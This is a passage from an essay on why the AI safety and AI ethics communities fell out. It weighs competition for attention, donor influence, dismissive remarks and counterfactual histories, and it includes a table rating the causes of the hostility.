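Once governments wanted advice about AI, the two communities had a reason to compete, whatever their history. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* takes roughly this view, arguing that the fields' different intellectual traditions hardly affect the policies they recommend, and that political attention, academic competition and the involvement of big technology companies caused the suspicion between them.

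The strength of this objection depends on whether one field gained at the other's expense. Häggström points out that if the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed, every headline about extinction takes some away from AI ethics, but if the headlines increase the total, both fields can gain. He cites a study by Erich Grunewald of several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023. Grunewald found a substantial rise in most of them over the rest of that year. ChatGPT could have caused the rise, so the study can't show that talk of extinction helped.

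Both sides could still have read the same events correctly. In an invented example, attention to AI's dangers doubles from 100 units to 200, while AI ethics' share falls from half to two-fifths. AI ethics then gets 80 units instead of 50, but a rival gets 120, so AI ethics researchers could feel pushed aside even though attention to their field had grown.

A coalition could have softened this kind of rivalry without ending it. Ethics scholars who helped run safety grants would have had a stake in the larger pool of money. But a minister with 20 summit seats to fill would still have had to leave people out, and those people would still have complained. The quarrel of 2023 would probably have happened in some form in all three histories, though people would have talked less about billionaires.

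### How people inside the field judge its mistakes

Most retrospectives from within AI safety focus on how its habits limited its influence, not on how they lost it goodwill among ethics researchers. An article in Transformer attributes the movement's political weakness in 2026 to its staying behind closed doors, which left a gap that industry lobbyists and populists filled. The article also recalls the interviews with 17 safety experts, whose main complaints about the field included excessive theory and insularity. Only two of the 17 dwelt on relations with AI ethics. On the EA Forum, guneyulasturker asked which of AI safety's mistakes the new field of AI welfare should avoid, giving the example of a training system built too much around researchers. One reply complained that the field assumes AI will resemble an animal. Neither the post nor that reply mentioned the rift.

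Häggström offers a psychological explanation for the rift, which he admits is speculative. He thinks arguments about people living thousands of years from now may have persuaded ethics researchers that the danger wasn't urgent. He would now simply tell them that AI could kill them and their families within years. AI safety advocates could have made this argument without a new donor, although "within years" would have been harder to claim in 2015, when few experts expected such rapid progress.

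bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, a personal blog, gives funding much more weight and claims that the divide between the fields matches a divide between their funders almost perfectly. The same pattern would appear if donors simply chose people who already agreed with them, so it can't show what different funding would have done. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the question of funding and incentives to sociologists and anthropologists, who would have to study the two communities directly.

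### What the advocates could and couldn't change

The verdicts below are editorial judgements too. The last column rates the evidence that each cause contributed to hostility towards AI safety in particular.

| Cause | Did patronage produce it? | Could advocates have changed it? | Evidence that it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that machines will escape control | No | Hardly | Strong |
| Longtermist arguments | Partly: donors helped to spread them | Yes, by arguing from people alive now | Moderate |
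| Ties to AI companies | Largely | Yes, especially from 2017 to 2021 | Moderate |
| Donors' reputations | Yes | Partly, from about 2015 | Moderate |
| Unequal money and access | Largely | Partly, by sharing both | Moderate |
| A mostly white, male and elite membership | Only slightly: AI research already had one | Partly, and slowly | Moderate |
| Dismissive remarks about ethics work | No | Yes | Moderate |
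| Google's treatment of its ethics team | No | No, but they could have protested | Weak |
| ChatGPT and the contest for influence | Partly, through early support for OpenAI | Hardly | Strong on timing |

The disagreement in the first row, about loss of control, limits what any coalition could have done. Bristow and colleagues point out that it also feeds arguments about urgency, resources and even good faith. A researcher who thinks the chance of losing control is negligible may wonder why anyone else claims to be frightened. Friendly contact could have made that researcher less likely to suspect insincerity, but it wouldn't have made the danger look any more likely.

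Dismissive remarks were the easiest thing to change, because no donor had asked for them. The grievances that Bristow and colleagues list include safety advocates calling ethics researchers' concerns "pet issues", treating them as arguments about status, and gloating over their own press coverage.

In all three histories, Google's managers would have pushed Gebru out, and she would still have become a famous and independent critic. OpenAI or a competitor would probably also have released a chatbot, though perhaps somewhat later. But the two communities could have known each other better by March 2023. The pause letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. If the communities had worked together for several years, the letter's drafters could have shown its authors a draft and added their demands for disclosure and company liability. Mitchell might then have signed, though Gebru would probably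 still have refused.
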